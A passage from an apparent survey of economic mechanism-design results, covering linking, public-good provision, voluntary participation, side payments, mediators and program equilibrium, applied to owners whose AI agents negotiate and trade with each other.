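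A seller with a value of $0 gains $15 on average by claiming $80. To stay within its quota, it must then claim $0 for an object it values at $80, and sell that object for $50 or $10. This costs it $55 on average compared with an honest report, so the two lies together lose $40. A few false reports are unavoidable, because a seller with 100 objects will rarely have exactly 50 of each kind. On average there are about 4 false reports in 100 deals and about 40 in 10,000, and the share of wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of deals grows. Figueroa and Skreta note that the method relies on the law of large numbers. With only a few deals, false reports would make up a larger share.

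Susan Athey and Ilya Segal (2013) studied values that persist or change over time, which a fixed quota does not suit. Their scheme pays each participant according to how its latest report changes the others' expected future payoffs, and the payments sum to zero. If participants are patient enough, and today's values gradually lose their influence on later ones, everyone prefers to stay in the scheme at every stage.

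Linking suits firms whose agents deal with each other every day, for instance over computing time or freight. The owners must accept the series as a whole, including the occasional sale at a loss when a quota runs out. The original constraint returns if an agent may refuse each deal separately, or if an owner can open a new account to get a fresh quota whenever the old one becomes inconvenient.

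## What is proved for groups that need many to join

Some arrangements need the consent of many owners. For example, firms whose agents trade on a platform might want to jointly fund a register of agents that break contracts, or all give up a tool that mostly shifts money between them. Such a plan can fail because owners understate what it is worth to them to pay less. It can also fail when the plan's worth to each owner is common knowledge, because an owner who stays out may still benefit for free.

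### When a single refusal stops the project

Suppose *n* owners consider the register. Its total cost is 0.2*n*, or 0.2 per owner, because more owners bring more agents to check. Each owner's value for the register is private and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The register drives offenders out of the market, so every owner benefits, including those who pay nothing. The average value is 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.3 per owner, and in a large group the register is almost certainly worth having.

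Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that if every owner must agree to a project and the owners' values are independent, the probability that they approve a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. The result holds under mild conditions for every bargaining procedure. In one of their examples, a large group turns down a project that everyone knew from the start was worthwhile.

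The cause is the same information rent that rules out fully efficient trade between two traders. If the group will build the register whatever anyone reports, every owner will report a value of 0 and pay nothing. A scheme can collect more only by making the decision depend on the reports, so that an owner who understates its value risks losing the register. As in the two-trader case, an owner with value *v* then counts as only *2v − 1* toward the budget. To cover the cost, *2v − 1* must average at least 0.2 when the project goes ahead, so the owners' average value in those cases must be at least 0.6.

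Two owners often reach that average. With 100 owners, the average value is nearly always between 0.44 and 0.56, so the scheme almost always has to reject the register. A direct calculation shows that even the best scheme builds it less than once in a thousand times.

Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains the result from the owner's point of view. An honest report costs a high-value owner about as much in a large group as in a small one. But the risk that a false report will stop the project shrinks as the group grows, until it no longer outweighs what the owner saves by reporting falsely.

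This depends on total cost growing with the group. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman 2002) describes a result by Martin Hellwig for projects of limited size whose total cost stays fixed. Each owner's share of the cost then falls in proportion to *1/n*. If the project goes ahead only when enough owners report a high value, the chance that one report decides the outcome falls more slowly, in proportion to *1/√n*. With 10,000 owners, a single report might still be decisive about 1 percent of the time, while each owner contributes only a ten-thousandth of the cost. Large groups can therefore pay for such projects. Shared software may fit this description, but a register that has to investigate every new agent does not.

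The result also depends on independent values. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that correlation can make large groups efficient even if the scheme is never allowed to charge an owner. Suppose a project brings in 0.6 per owner and harms each owner by either 0 or 1. The owners don't know how common the harm is and consider every frequency equally likely. In a group of 100, a harmed owner thinks there is a 2 percent chance that all the others are harmed too, while an unharmed owner puts this chance at only 0.02 percent. If the scheme compensates harmed owners only when all 100 report harm, unharmed owners therefore have little reason to pretend.

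In this example, the compensation is about 18 per owner, or 1,830 in total. The project would have brought in only 60, and in this case it does not go ahead. Somebody must be able to lend the scheme the 1,830, and the owners could collect it at any time by agreeing to report harm. Pesendorfer also considers schemes that may never run a deficit and finds a much weaker result, that the project still has a positive chance of going ahead in large groups.

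### Why markets for private goods improve with size

Adding participants has the opposite effect in an ordinary market. *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* (Gresik and Satterthwaite, 1989) calculates how much the best voluntary, balanced scheme loses when equal numbers of buyers and sellers each trade one unit and all values and costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The table compares these results with the same calculation for the register.

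| Participants | Register goes ahead | Gain lost, register | Gain lost, market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 7% | 15.6% |
| 8 | 40% | 47% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 28% | 62% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 11% | 85% | 0.17% |

Two owners do better with the register than with a sale, but eight do better with a sale. In a market, a buyer who understates what the object is worth to it may lose the object to someone else. With many competitors, it also has little chance of lowering the price, so it takes that risk for almost no gain. An owner who understates the value of the register still receives the same register as everyone else.

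A designer would have to adjust the rules of Gresik and Satterthwaite's scheme to each new distribution of values. Ordinary markets don't need this adjustment. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) studies a market that sets the price where reported demand equals reported supply. With *m* buyers and *m* sellers, traders misreport by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as *1/m*, and the lost gains from trade shrink at least as fast as *1/m²*, so doubling the number of traders cuts the loss to roughly a quarter or less. This holds in every equilibrium, so the traders do not have to find a particular one.

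However, the price must respond to the reports. Gresik and Satterthwaite found that a fixed price of 1/2 loses 25 percent of the gains with one pair and still loses 12.6 percent with twelve pairs. When too many buyers want to trade at that price, a lottery decides who gets to buy, and the buyers who would gain most can lose out.

### Charging for access

The register becomes more like a private good if the platform can withhold it. Suppose the platform keeps the list private and answers queries about particular agents only for owners who pay a fee *p*. Owners with values above *p* subscribe, so the fee raises *p(1 − p)* per owner in the group. A fee of about 0.28 covers the cost of 0.2. At that fee, 72 percent of owners subscribe, and the gain is 0.262 per owner, or 87 percent of the possible 0.3.

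The missing 13 percent is the value that the other 28 percent of owners would have got from the register. Serving them would cost nothing, but if the platform let them in without paying, nobody would pay. *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden, 1997) describes this as a trade-off in which exclusion gives owners a reason not to understate their values but wastes some of the benefit.

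How much it wastes depends on the cost:

| Cost per owner | Lowest fee that covers it | Owners served | Possible gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 89% | 98% |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 72% | 87% |
| 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.30 | none | 0% | 0% |

No fee can raise more than 0.25 per owner, so projects that cost between 0.25 and 0.5 per owner fail even though they would be worthwhile. Norman proved that this limit applies to every voluntary scheme that pays for itself. As the group grows, the chance of getting the project goes to one if the best fee raises more than the cost, and to zero if it raises less. In a large group, a fixed fee does almost as well as any other scheme, and it has the same practical advantages as a fixed price between two traders.

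In a group of ordinary size, the fee needs a safety margin. With 100 owners and a fee of 0.28, the number of subscribers varies enough that revenue covers the cost only a little more than half the time. A fee of 0.35 covers it about 94 percent of the time and keeps about three quarters of the possible gain. With 10,000 owners, a fee of 0.29 almost always covers the cost.

Norman also considers a provider that maximizes profit. In a large group, it offers the project in the same cases as a benevolent planner would, but it charges too much. It would charge 0.5 for the register. At that price, the register would serve half the owners and achieve 58 percent of the possible gain, including the provider's profit. A platform that owns the only register therefore still has a reason to build it, and the owners' main complaint will be about the price. If the provider can also choose the project's size,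 it generally makes the project too small.

### Levies, early consent and better defaults

Without exclusion, owners can still get the register if a majority vote binds everyone. A levy of 0.2 on each owner would pay for it in full and leave 80 percent of them better off, so a majority would approve. The remaining 20 percent would lose 0.1 each on average. Spread over the whole group, that loss is only 0.02 per owner, compared with the net gain of 0.3. But the group cannot compensate the losers voluntarily, because it does not know who they are and every other owner would claim to be one of them.

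Owners who sign before they learn their values have no such conflict, because each expects to gain 0.3 from the levy. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies a harder case, in which nobody knows beforehand whether the typical owner will want the project, so the group can't decide in advance and has to learn from the owners' reports. Hellwig shows that a balanced scheme can still be efficient but, as with two traders, only if the owners consent early or an outsider covers the deficit.

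Another approach changes what happens if bargaining fails. Neeman's example is a town whose residents dislike the pollution from a factory. If the firm has the right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and they understate how much they suffer. If every resident can forbid pollution, the firm must compensate all of them, and they exaggerate. Rob (1989) analyzed this second case in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*. As the town grows, the claims become too large for the factory to open profitably. Neeman proposes a default between the two extremes, in which the firm may produce up to some level and anything else requires an agreement. Residents then have incentives both to understate and to exaggerate, and these counteract each other.

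In an example with 15 residents, a fully efficient and voluntary agreement is possible if the default allows between 53.1 and 53.8 percent of full production. This range is narrow, and with slightly more curved preferences no such default exists. Neeman's result for large towns is more robust. When everyone knows the firm's profit, residents' preferences are independent, and payoffs are proportional to production, a suitable default lets all residents take part willingly. Only the firm may need to be forced into arbitration, and its resulting loss shrinks exponentially as the town grows.

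The coercion is small largely because the default is already close to the right outcome. In a large town, the average harm is predictable, so the default can forbid nearly all production when production is inefficient and allow nearly all of it when it is efficient. Arbitration then handles the rare exceptions. A platform could similarly ban the market-price tool by default and let an owner who wants it apply to an arbitrator. The platform would have to know whether the tool's costs usually exceed its benefits, but not how any individual owner values it.

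### Staying out when everyone knows the values

In the cases so far, one owner's refusal stops the whole project. If the others can go ahead without that owner, free riding can make the plan fail even when nobody has private information.

*Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) extends a result that the two first proved in 1999. Owners decide whether to join, and those who join then choose the project size that is best for them. They pay through what economists call a Lindahl scheme, in which each member's payment reflects how much it values the last unit. In one example, owner 1 has 3 units of money and owner 2 has 4. A project of size *y* costs *y*, and is worth *2 ln y* to owner 1 and *3 ln y* to owner 2. If both join, they build 5 units, of which owner 1 pays for 2 and owner 2 pays for 3.

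Owner 1's payoff is then 4.22. If it stays out, owner 2 builds 3 units alone and owner 1 gets 5.20. Owner 2 also prefers to stay out, since it then gets 6.08 instead of 5.83. With preferences of this form, an owner wants to join only if it would pay at least 63 percent of the cost. If its share is smaller, the project shrinks too little when it stays out to make joining worthwhile. At most one owner can meet this condition. If each owner in the example had a twin, none of the four would want to join a group of the other three.

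The usual test of individual rationality misses this problem because it compares joining with having no project. Saijo and Yamato calculate that, when all owners are alike, an owner in a group of ten would stay only if at least 6 of the other 9 would leave with it. In a group of a hundred, at least 63 of the other 99 would have to leave.

#### All-or-nothing projects

Projects that cannot be scaled down are different. Suppose ten owners each value a project at 1, it costs 2.5, and those who join share the cost equally. At least three must join for the project to be worth building. If exactly three join, each pays 0.83 and gains 0.17, and none of them wants to leave because the project would then fail. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that all-or-nothing projects have efficient equilibria, while participation by everyone is not an equilibrium in Saijo and Yamato's setting.

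Choosing the three is difficult because each of the other seven owners gains 1. If the owners can't coordinate and each joins with the same probability, that probability is about 9 percent in equilibrium. The project, worth 10 in total, then goes ahead only about 6 percent of the time.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, use a model of this kind to question the idea that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will always reach an efficient outcome. They argue that voluntary bargaining includes the freedom not to take part. Outcomes in their model range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. In experiments, Hong and Lim (2016) found a smaller loss of efficiency than this theory predicts.

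In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that in their model, two parties who can write any contract they like always reach an efficient outcome, even if either can refuse to negotiate. With three or more parties, there are situations in which every equilibrium they consider plausible is inefficient. So two owners who know each other's values only have the problem of keeping their promises, while a larger group may fail to reach an agreement at all.

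These models give each owner one chance to join. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022) lets negotiations continue with those who stayed out. Everyone then eventually joins in every equilibrium of a standard type, provided the talks do not break off first. AI agents can easily negotiate many rounds, so the assumption that talks continue is more plausible for them than for governments. The result also requires binding agreements that members can extend to newcomers. Any delay is a loss if the benefits begin only when the last owner has signed.

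### Why only three owners stay in

A simple model shows how small a voluntary group can be. Each of *n* owners chooses an effort *q*, such as how thoroughly to test its own agents for security flaws. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every owner, and an owner's effort reduces that owner's payoff by *q²/2*. The owners have common knowledge of all this, and those who join choose the effort that is best for the members as a group.

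1. An owner acting alone compares a benefit of 1 per unit with a marginal cost of *q*, and chooses *q = 1*.
2. In a group of *k* members, each unit benefits *k* members, so each member chooses *q = k*.
3. Total effort is then *k²* from the members and *n − k* from the outsiders.
4. A member's payoff is *n − k + k²/2*, and an outsider's is *n − k + k² − 1/2*.
5. A member who leaves gets an outsider's payoff in a group of *k − 1*. Compared with staying, it gains *(k − 1)(k − 3)/2*.

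That gain is negative for a group of two, zero for three and positive for any larger group. No more than three owners will therefore stay in, however many could benefit. With ten owners, the payoffs are:

| Members | Payoff of a member | Payoff if it leaves | Possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12% |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 22% |
| 8 | 34 | 51.5 | 76% |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 100% |

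Full cooperation would raise each owner's payoff from 9.5 to 50. An owner who leaves the full group saves 49.5 in costs and loses only 18 in benefits, 9 from its own lower effort and 9 because the other nine owners each reduce their effort by one unit. With 100 owners, the stable group still has three members and achieves about 0.1 percent of the possible gain.

The exact limit of three comes from linear benefits and quadratic costs. In the early 1990s, Scott Barrett and others found in several such models of environmental treaties that large and effective agreements do not form, especially when there is much to gain from them. Yet Ronald Mitchell's 2018 list contains 1,270 environmental agreements among three or more countries, counting amendments and protocols. Some have many members and have made a real difference, so the models are too pessimistic as a general forecast. However, the number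 of countries that signed a treaty does not show how much they changed their behavior.

### Requiring a minimum number of members

The obvious remedy is a clause under which the agreement takes effect only if enough owners sign. If all ten must sign, an owner that refuses can't free-ride on the others, because its refusal blocks the agreement. Each owner therefore compares the 50 it gets by signing with the 9.5 it would get without an agreement, and signing is clearly better.

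The threat behind the clause is hard to carry out. Suppose nine owners have signed and the tenth refuses. The nine get 9.5 each if they let the agreement lapse and 41.5 each if they drop the clause and go ahead, so they have a strong reason to drop it. The tenth owner would then get 81.5. An owner who foresees this will refuse to sign, so the clause works only if the signatories can't change it later.

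A partial version of the threat may hold without any clause. The three-member limit assumes that when one owner leaves, the others stay. Suppose instead that eight owners have joined and all of them think several steps ahead. If one leaves, the remaining group of seven is unstable, and two more will leave. The group then holds at five because a further departure would reduce it to three. The first owner to leave would end up with 29.5 instead of 34, so all eight stay and achieve 76 percent of the possible gain. This requires every owner to predict the whole chain correctly and to trust the others to do the same. AI agents may be better at such calculations than people, but one owner who expects the others to stay is enough to break the group.

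A lower threshold, such as eight of ten, gives up some of the gain but makes the agreement less vulnerable to one stubborn owner. It also makes owners compete to stay out again, because with eight members each outsider gets 65.5 and each member gets 34. Under any threshold above two, nobody signing is also an equilibrium, since one signature changes nothing. A platform can reduce the risk of that outcome by making signatures free and non-binding until the threshold is reached.

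When owners have private information, Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies to a unanimity clause. The clause gives every owner a reason to join, but no reason to report honestly what the agreement is worth to them. If payments depend on the reports, each owner will sign and claim a low value. If payments are equal, owners whose values really are low will use their veto. In the register example, 100 owners would all say yes under this rule less than once in a thousand times. A group that faces both free riding and private information needs a threshold high enough to discourage free riding but low enough that owners with low values cannot block the project, and such a threshold may not exist.

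### Shutting outsiders out, and punishing them

Exclusion works better, even when it is partial. Suppose outsiders in the ten-owner model receive only a share *s* of the benefit from the members' efforts, and nothing else changes. A group of *k* is stable if *s* is no more than *(k + 1)/(2(k − 1))*. Four owners will stay in when outsiders receive 80 percent of the benefit, six at 70 percent, and all ten at 60 percent. If outsiders receive half or less, a group of any size is stable.

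Half is enough because a member's effort offsets half of the benefit it receives from the group. An outsider that gets less than half is therefore worse off than a member. Since everyone joins, nobody goes without the benefit, unlike the 28 percent of owners who would not pay for the register. A platform might achieve this by sharing security findings with members at once and with others only after a delay, if the delay removed enough of the findings' value.

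The platform must also be able to refuse to sell access later. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which the only equilibrium is inefficient even though members can exclude outsiders. This happens because some owners do better by letting others build the project and then negotiating for access. Suppose three owners each value a project at 1 and it costs 1.8. If all three contribute, each gains 0.4. If one waits, the other two will still build it, because it is worth 2 to them. Once it exists, admitting the third owner costs nothing, and an even split of the value of access gives that owner 0.5. A published rule that latecomers pay at least as much as founders would remove the advantage of waiting, as long as members cannot waive the rule when a latecomer asks to join.

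Sanctions change the same comparison by making it worse to stay out. In the ten-owner model, a fine of 31.5 on any owner who stays out would sustain full cooperation. For 100 owners, the fine would have to be about 4,800, close to the 4,900 that each member would gain from full cooperation. Dixit and Olson likewise conclude that a form of coercion can restore efficiency.

Someone must have the power to collect the fine, and a voluntary group usually lacks it. Its members can refuse to trade with outsiders, but then they lose those trades too. Each of nine members would gain 8.5 if the tenth joined, so they would accept some loss to bring it in. But once the tenth has refused for good, the boycott costs them money and brings them nothing. The boycott also has its own free-rider problem, because punishing outsiders benefits every member, including those who quietly keep trading with outsiders.

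When owners differ, sanctions can also make an owner consent to a scheme that leaves it worse off than having no scheme. In the two-owner example, a penalty of 0.10 for refusing would make owner 2 accept the tool ban without a side payment, although the ban leaves it 0.05 worse off than it was before the proposal. When all ten owners are alike, a fine that no one ends up paying leaves each owner with 50 instead of the 9.5 it would have without the scheme.

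## What is proved for agents that can bind themselves

Even when owners know what each outcome is worth to everyone, they may fail to reach the best one because each owner would break a promise to help reach it. Binding commitments can solve this. AI agents may find them easier to make than people do, since a program can publish a rule and then follow it automatically. But an owner can also use a commitment to enlarge its own share at the group's expense, so the outcome depends heavily on which commitments the rules allow.

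### Promises to pay

The simplest commitment is a side payment. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, study games whose players can make binding promises of money before they act. In an example of theirs, two owners can each contribute one unit to a shared project. A unit costs its contributor 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each owner, and the second is worth 3. The payoffs, with owner 1's first, are:

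| | Owner 2 contributes | Owner 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Owner 1 holds back | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back is a dominant strategy for each owner, yet both prefer (2, 2) to the (0, 0) they end up with.

Now suppose each owner promises to pay the other 2 if the other contributes. An owner that contributes alone then gets 1 instead of −1, and the other gets 2 instead of 4. Contributing is now at least as good as holding back, whatever the other owner does. If both contribute, the two payments cancel and each owner gets 2.

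This would solve the problem, except that owner 1 can do better by promising instead to pay owner 2 an amount of 1.01 for every unit that either of them contributes. The payment for owner 2's unit is just enough to make owner 2 contribute alone. The payment for owner 1's own unit penalizes owner 1 for contributing, so it no longer wants to. Owner 2 then contributes and gets 0.01, while owner 1 holds back and gets 2.99, so the total falls from 4 to 3. Owner 2 has the same incentive, and Jackson and Wilkie show that every equilibrium of this game with promises is inefficient.

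The test for two players uses the "solo payoff", which is the most a player could secure if it alone could make promises. An outcome can result from definite (non-random) promises only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. In the example, each owner's solo payoff is 3, but no outcome is worth as much as 6 in total, so none can result from definite promises.

Other prisoner's dilemmas pass the test. Suppose each owner gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. An owner that defects alone then has to pay the other 1 to accept this, which leaves the defector with 3, no more than it gets from cooperating. Whether unilateral promises fail in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in such dilemmas, is too sweeping when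 it cites Jackson and Wilkie for the view that they fail there.

### Promises that backfire

Promises can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that was there before. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other:

| | Owner 2 swerves | Owner 2 goes straight |
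|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Owner 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when owner 1 swerves and owner 2 goes straight, and this is an equilibrium. Now suppose owner 1 promises owner 2 a payment of 20 if that happens. Owner 1's payoff there drops to −19, which is worse than a crash, so going straight becomes its dominant strategy and owner 2 has to swerve. Owner 1 gets 2 instead of 1, owner 2 gets nothing, and owner 1 never pays the 20. If owner 2 at the same time promises owner 1 a payment of 20 for the reverse outcome, both go straight and lose 10 each.

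Making promises in turn does not help as long as each owner can answer the other's promise, because each can still secure its solo payoff. An ordinary two-sided contract does not protect an owner either, since the other owner may later make a new promise that undoes part of it. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that the contract would also have to forbid any further contracts between the parties.

The results are much more favorable with three or more players. An owner can bind itself not to take an action by promising each of the others a large sum if it does. A single other owner could cancel this promise by offering the same sum back, but if there are two others, either would have to offer back twice what it stands to receive. Every equilibrium of the original game therefore remains an equilibrium when promises are allowed, and promises can sustain any outcome that all players like at least as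 much as some equilibrium. Two owners can get the same benefit by adding a third party with no stake in the outcome, such as an escrow service that holds their deposits. But the advantage shrinks if all owners except one can coordinate, since together they can cancel the remaining owner's promises. The result also assumes that nobody can avoid the promise stage, though in larger groups an owner may gain by refusing to negotiate.

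In the example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, free promises can sustain the tool ban with only two owners. Owner 1 can secure 4.57 by offering 0.05 to owner 2 for leaving the tool off, and owner 2 cannot secure more than 3.90 by any promise of its own. The ban can hold because these solo payoffs add up to exactly 8.47, the total under the ban. Owner 2 can't take the money and turn the tool back on, since the payment depends on the tool staying off. But owner 1 keeps the entire gain of 0.67.

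What is best for the owners may also be bad for their customers. When two sellers compete on price, their profits fall to zero. Suppose each promises that, if it undercuts the monopoly price, it will pay its rival half of the monopoly profit. Undercutting then gains nothing, and Jackson and Wilkie show that promises of this kind can keep both sellers at the monopoly price. Such promises cannot sustain collusion when sellers choose quantities instead of prices, at least in the standard case with linear demand.

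### Promising a little at a time

Geffner and colleagues keep the promises but limit how much anyone can promise at once. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Each owner promises payments for whichever outcomes it likes, up to a small cap per outcome. It may promise the money to other owners or promise to destroy it.
2. The promises become public and binding.
3. The owners vote on whether to hold another round. A single vote against ends the promising.
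4. The owners then act, and each pays what it has promised over all the rounds for the outcome that occurs.

In the main example, two owners each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If they choose differently, each loses 2. If both choose B, owner 1 gets 10 and owner 2 loses 3. Owner 2 does better with A whatever owner 1 chooses, so owner 1 also chooses A and both get 0, even though choosing B together would give them 7 in total.

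With a cap of 1, owner 1 promises owner 2 one more unit in each of six rounds, to be paid if both choose B. The payoffs for that outcome move in one-unit steps from (10, −3) to (4, 3). The owners then make no more promises, and both choose B.

Owner 1 would rather stop at (8, −1), but the punishment equilibrium deters it. If anyone departs from the schedule, both owners end the promising at once and choose A, which gives them 0. Choosing B alone would lower an owner's payoff by 2, and a single round of promises can change a payoff by no more than 1, so no owner can use promises to escape the punishment before the others stop. In Chicken, too, owner 1 would have to promise more than 11 to make going straight dominant. With a small cap, owner 2 can end the promising long before the total reaches that level, while the efficient equilibrium still exists.

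The main theorem applies to any finite game with any number of players. If a set of payoffs adds up to the highest total in the game and gives every player strictly more than a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium does, then for some positive cap, the staged procedure has an equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. This new equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the procedure onward, including after someone has deviated.

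An equilibrium is non-degenerate if every action that a player leaves unused is strictly worse than the ones it uses, and if the conditions that determine the players' probabilities have a solution that shifts only slightly when payoffs change a little. Most equilibria qualify. Geffner and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise:

| | Owner 2: A | Owner 2: B | Owner 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1: A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
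| Owner 1: B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Owner 1: C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and both choosing C gives the highest total. But if owner 2 chooses A, owner 1 gets 5 from either A or B. Owner 1 can break this tie in the first round, however low the cap, by promising to destroy a little money if both choose A and to pay owner 2 a little if only owner 2 switches to B. Both choosing A is then no longer an equilibrium. Both choose B instead, which gives owner 1 9 and owner 2 only 2, and owner 2 has no way to threaten owner 1. The procedure would have worked if both choosing A had paid each owner 5.5 instead of 5.

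A second theorem covers owners who cannot pay each other and can only destroy money. They can still reach any outcome that they all strictly prefer to the original equilibrium. Their promises to destroy money make deviations costly, and nobody has to destroy any if nobody deviates.

The punishment has a weakness that subgame perfection does not remove. If owner 1 stops after four rounds, B gives the owners 6 and 1, so both would do better to ignore the plan and choose B. If owner 1 expects this, it will stop early. The unanimity clause among ten owners had the same problem.

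The theorem gives no simple formula for the cap. For the tool ban, owner 2 prefers the tool by only 0.05, so the cap would have to be smaller than that. A smaller cap means more rounds, which would be less of a problem for software than for human negotiators. A more serious limit is that the players have to know all the payoffs. Geffner and colleagues leave private information as an open question.

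### Letting a mediator act

Owners can also commit without promising money. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe a mediator that asks players for the right to act on their behalf and then follows a rule announced in advance. The mediator cannot force anyone to use it, and a player that stays out acts for itself. Their later paper, *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), develops the idea further.

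For the project in which each contribution costs 5, the mediator could announce that it will contribute for both owners if both delegate to it, and will hold back for an owner that delegates alone. Owner 1's payoffs are then:

| Owner 1's choice | Owner 2 delegates | Owner 2 contributes directly | Owner 2 holds back directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Contribute directly | −1 | 2 | −1 |
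| Hold back directly | 0 | 4 | 0 |

An owner never does better by refusing to delegate. If owner 2 delegates, owner 1 gets 2 by delegating too and at most 0 by staying out. If owner 2 stays out, delegating gives owner 1 the same payoff as holding back. An owner unsure what the other will do can therefore delegate without risk, which is not true of the staged promises.

The same idea fixes the problem with the unanimity clause. In the model where ten owners each choose an effort, each gets 50 under full cooperation and 9.5 when they act separately. Suppose a mediator sets every owner's effort to 10 if all ten delegate, and otherwise sets the effort of those who did delegate to 1. An owner who refuses alone then gets 9.5. Even nine owners who left together and cooperated among themselves would get only 41.5 each. Monderer and Tennenholtz call an equilibrium that resists deviations by groups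 in this way a strong mediated equilibrium, and they obtain it in a wide range of games. The threat works because the mediator carries it out automatically. If the nine remaining owners can take back their authority after seeing the tenth refuse, they will, and the original problem returns.

Without money, a mediator can use only the game's own payoffs. It cannot get owner 2's consent to a plain tool ban, which lowers owner 2's payoff by 0.05. But it can make up for that loss if it also controls which models the owners deploy. Suppose it leaves the tool off and gives both owners the cheap model in 94 percent of negotiations, and in the other 6 percent gives owner 1 the strong model, which benefits owner 2. A direct calculation gives average payoffs of 4.55 and 3.91, and the total is only about 0.015 below the best possible. Both owners do better than they would by refusing, since an owner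 that refuses gets at most 3.90, provided the mediator then plays the original equilibrium strategy for the other owner.

In other games, a mediator cannot improve the outcome, but a contract with payments can. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which player 1 gets 0 from its first action and 1 from its second, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can get 10 if player 1 takes the first action, but gets nothing if player 1 takes the second. Without a payment, player 1 can never get more than 1, so a mediator cannot give it a reason to take the first action. A contract in which player 2 pays player 1 5 for taking the first action makes both better off.

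Tewolde and colleagues prove the same result for mediators and contracts. If all players strictly prefer a combination of actions to some Nash equilibrium, and they first propose and vote on a mediator or a contract, then there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which they get the payoffs of that combination. Experiments are needed to show whether language models find such equilibria.

### Programs that read each other's code

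A mediator has to be trustworthy. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two players can do without one if each submits a program that can read the other's source code. In a prisoner's dilemma, both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2 in the project example. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither wants to switch. Economists call this a program equilibrium.

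Adam Kalai and colleagues generalized the idea in 2010. Conditional commitments easily become circular, as when each side will cooperate only if the other's commitment leads it to cooperate. Their model avoids this by letting each player's commitment depend on which commitment device the other has chosen. They proved that two players can then reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least its security level, the lowest payoff the other can force it down to. This result is called the commitment folk theorem, after the usual name for results in which almost any reasonable outcome can be an equilibrium.

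Cooperation that depends on comparing code letter by letter is fragile. Two programs with the same logic will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes criticized the approach in 2012 because its programs cooperate only with the exact programs the equilibrium prescribes. Independent developers are unlikely to write identical agents.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program in 2019. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does against it. Without the unconditional cooperation, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If the probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 calls on average, and the two programs always cooperate. A program that always defects exploits the unconditional cooperation 5 percent of the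 time and gets an average payoff of 0.2 in the project example, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

### Proving private information

Françoise Forges extended the commitment folk theorem to games with private information in 2013. The outcomes still had to be incentive compatible, because commitment alone does not stop an owner from claiming values it does not have. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, drop this requirement by letting agents prove their private information and choose whom to prove it to.

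The seller with a cost of 0.3 and the buyer with a value of 0.5 failed to trade when each named a price, but they can trade if both submit the following program. If the other program is the same, it reveals its owner's cost or value, with proof, and the two trade at the midpoint whenever the value exceeds the cost. If the other program is different, it reveals nothing and does not trade. When both owners submit this program, the price is 0.4 and each gains 0.1.

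When all costs and values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a seller with cost *c* expects to gain *(1 − c)²/4* from this arrangement, and a buyer with value *v* expects to gain *v²/4*. Neither amount is negative, so every owner agrees to take part after learning their cost or value. On average, their gains add up to 1/6, which is the full gain from trade, and nobody has to subsidize them.

This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which assumes that a seller can pretend to have a higher cost. With proof, the seller can withhold its cost but cannot misstate it, so the scheme need not pay it an information rent. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the outcomes reachable with conditional disclosure are exactly the feasible ones that are interim individually rational. An outcome meets this condition if an owner of any type gets at least as much as it would if the others, not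 knowing its type, punished it for deviating.

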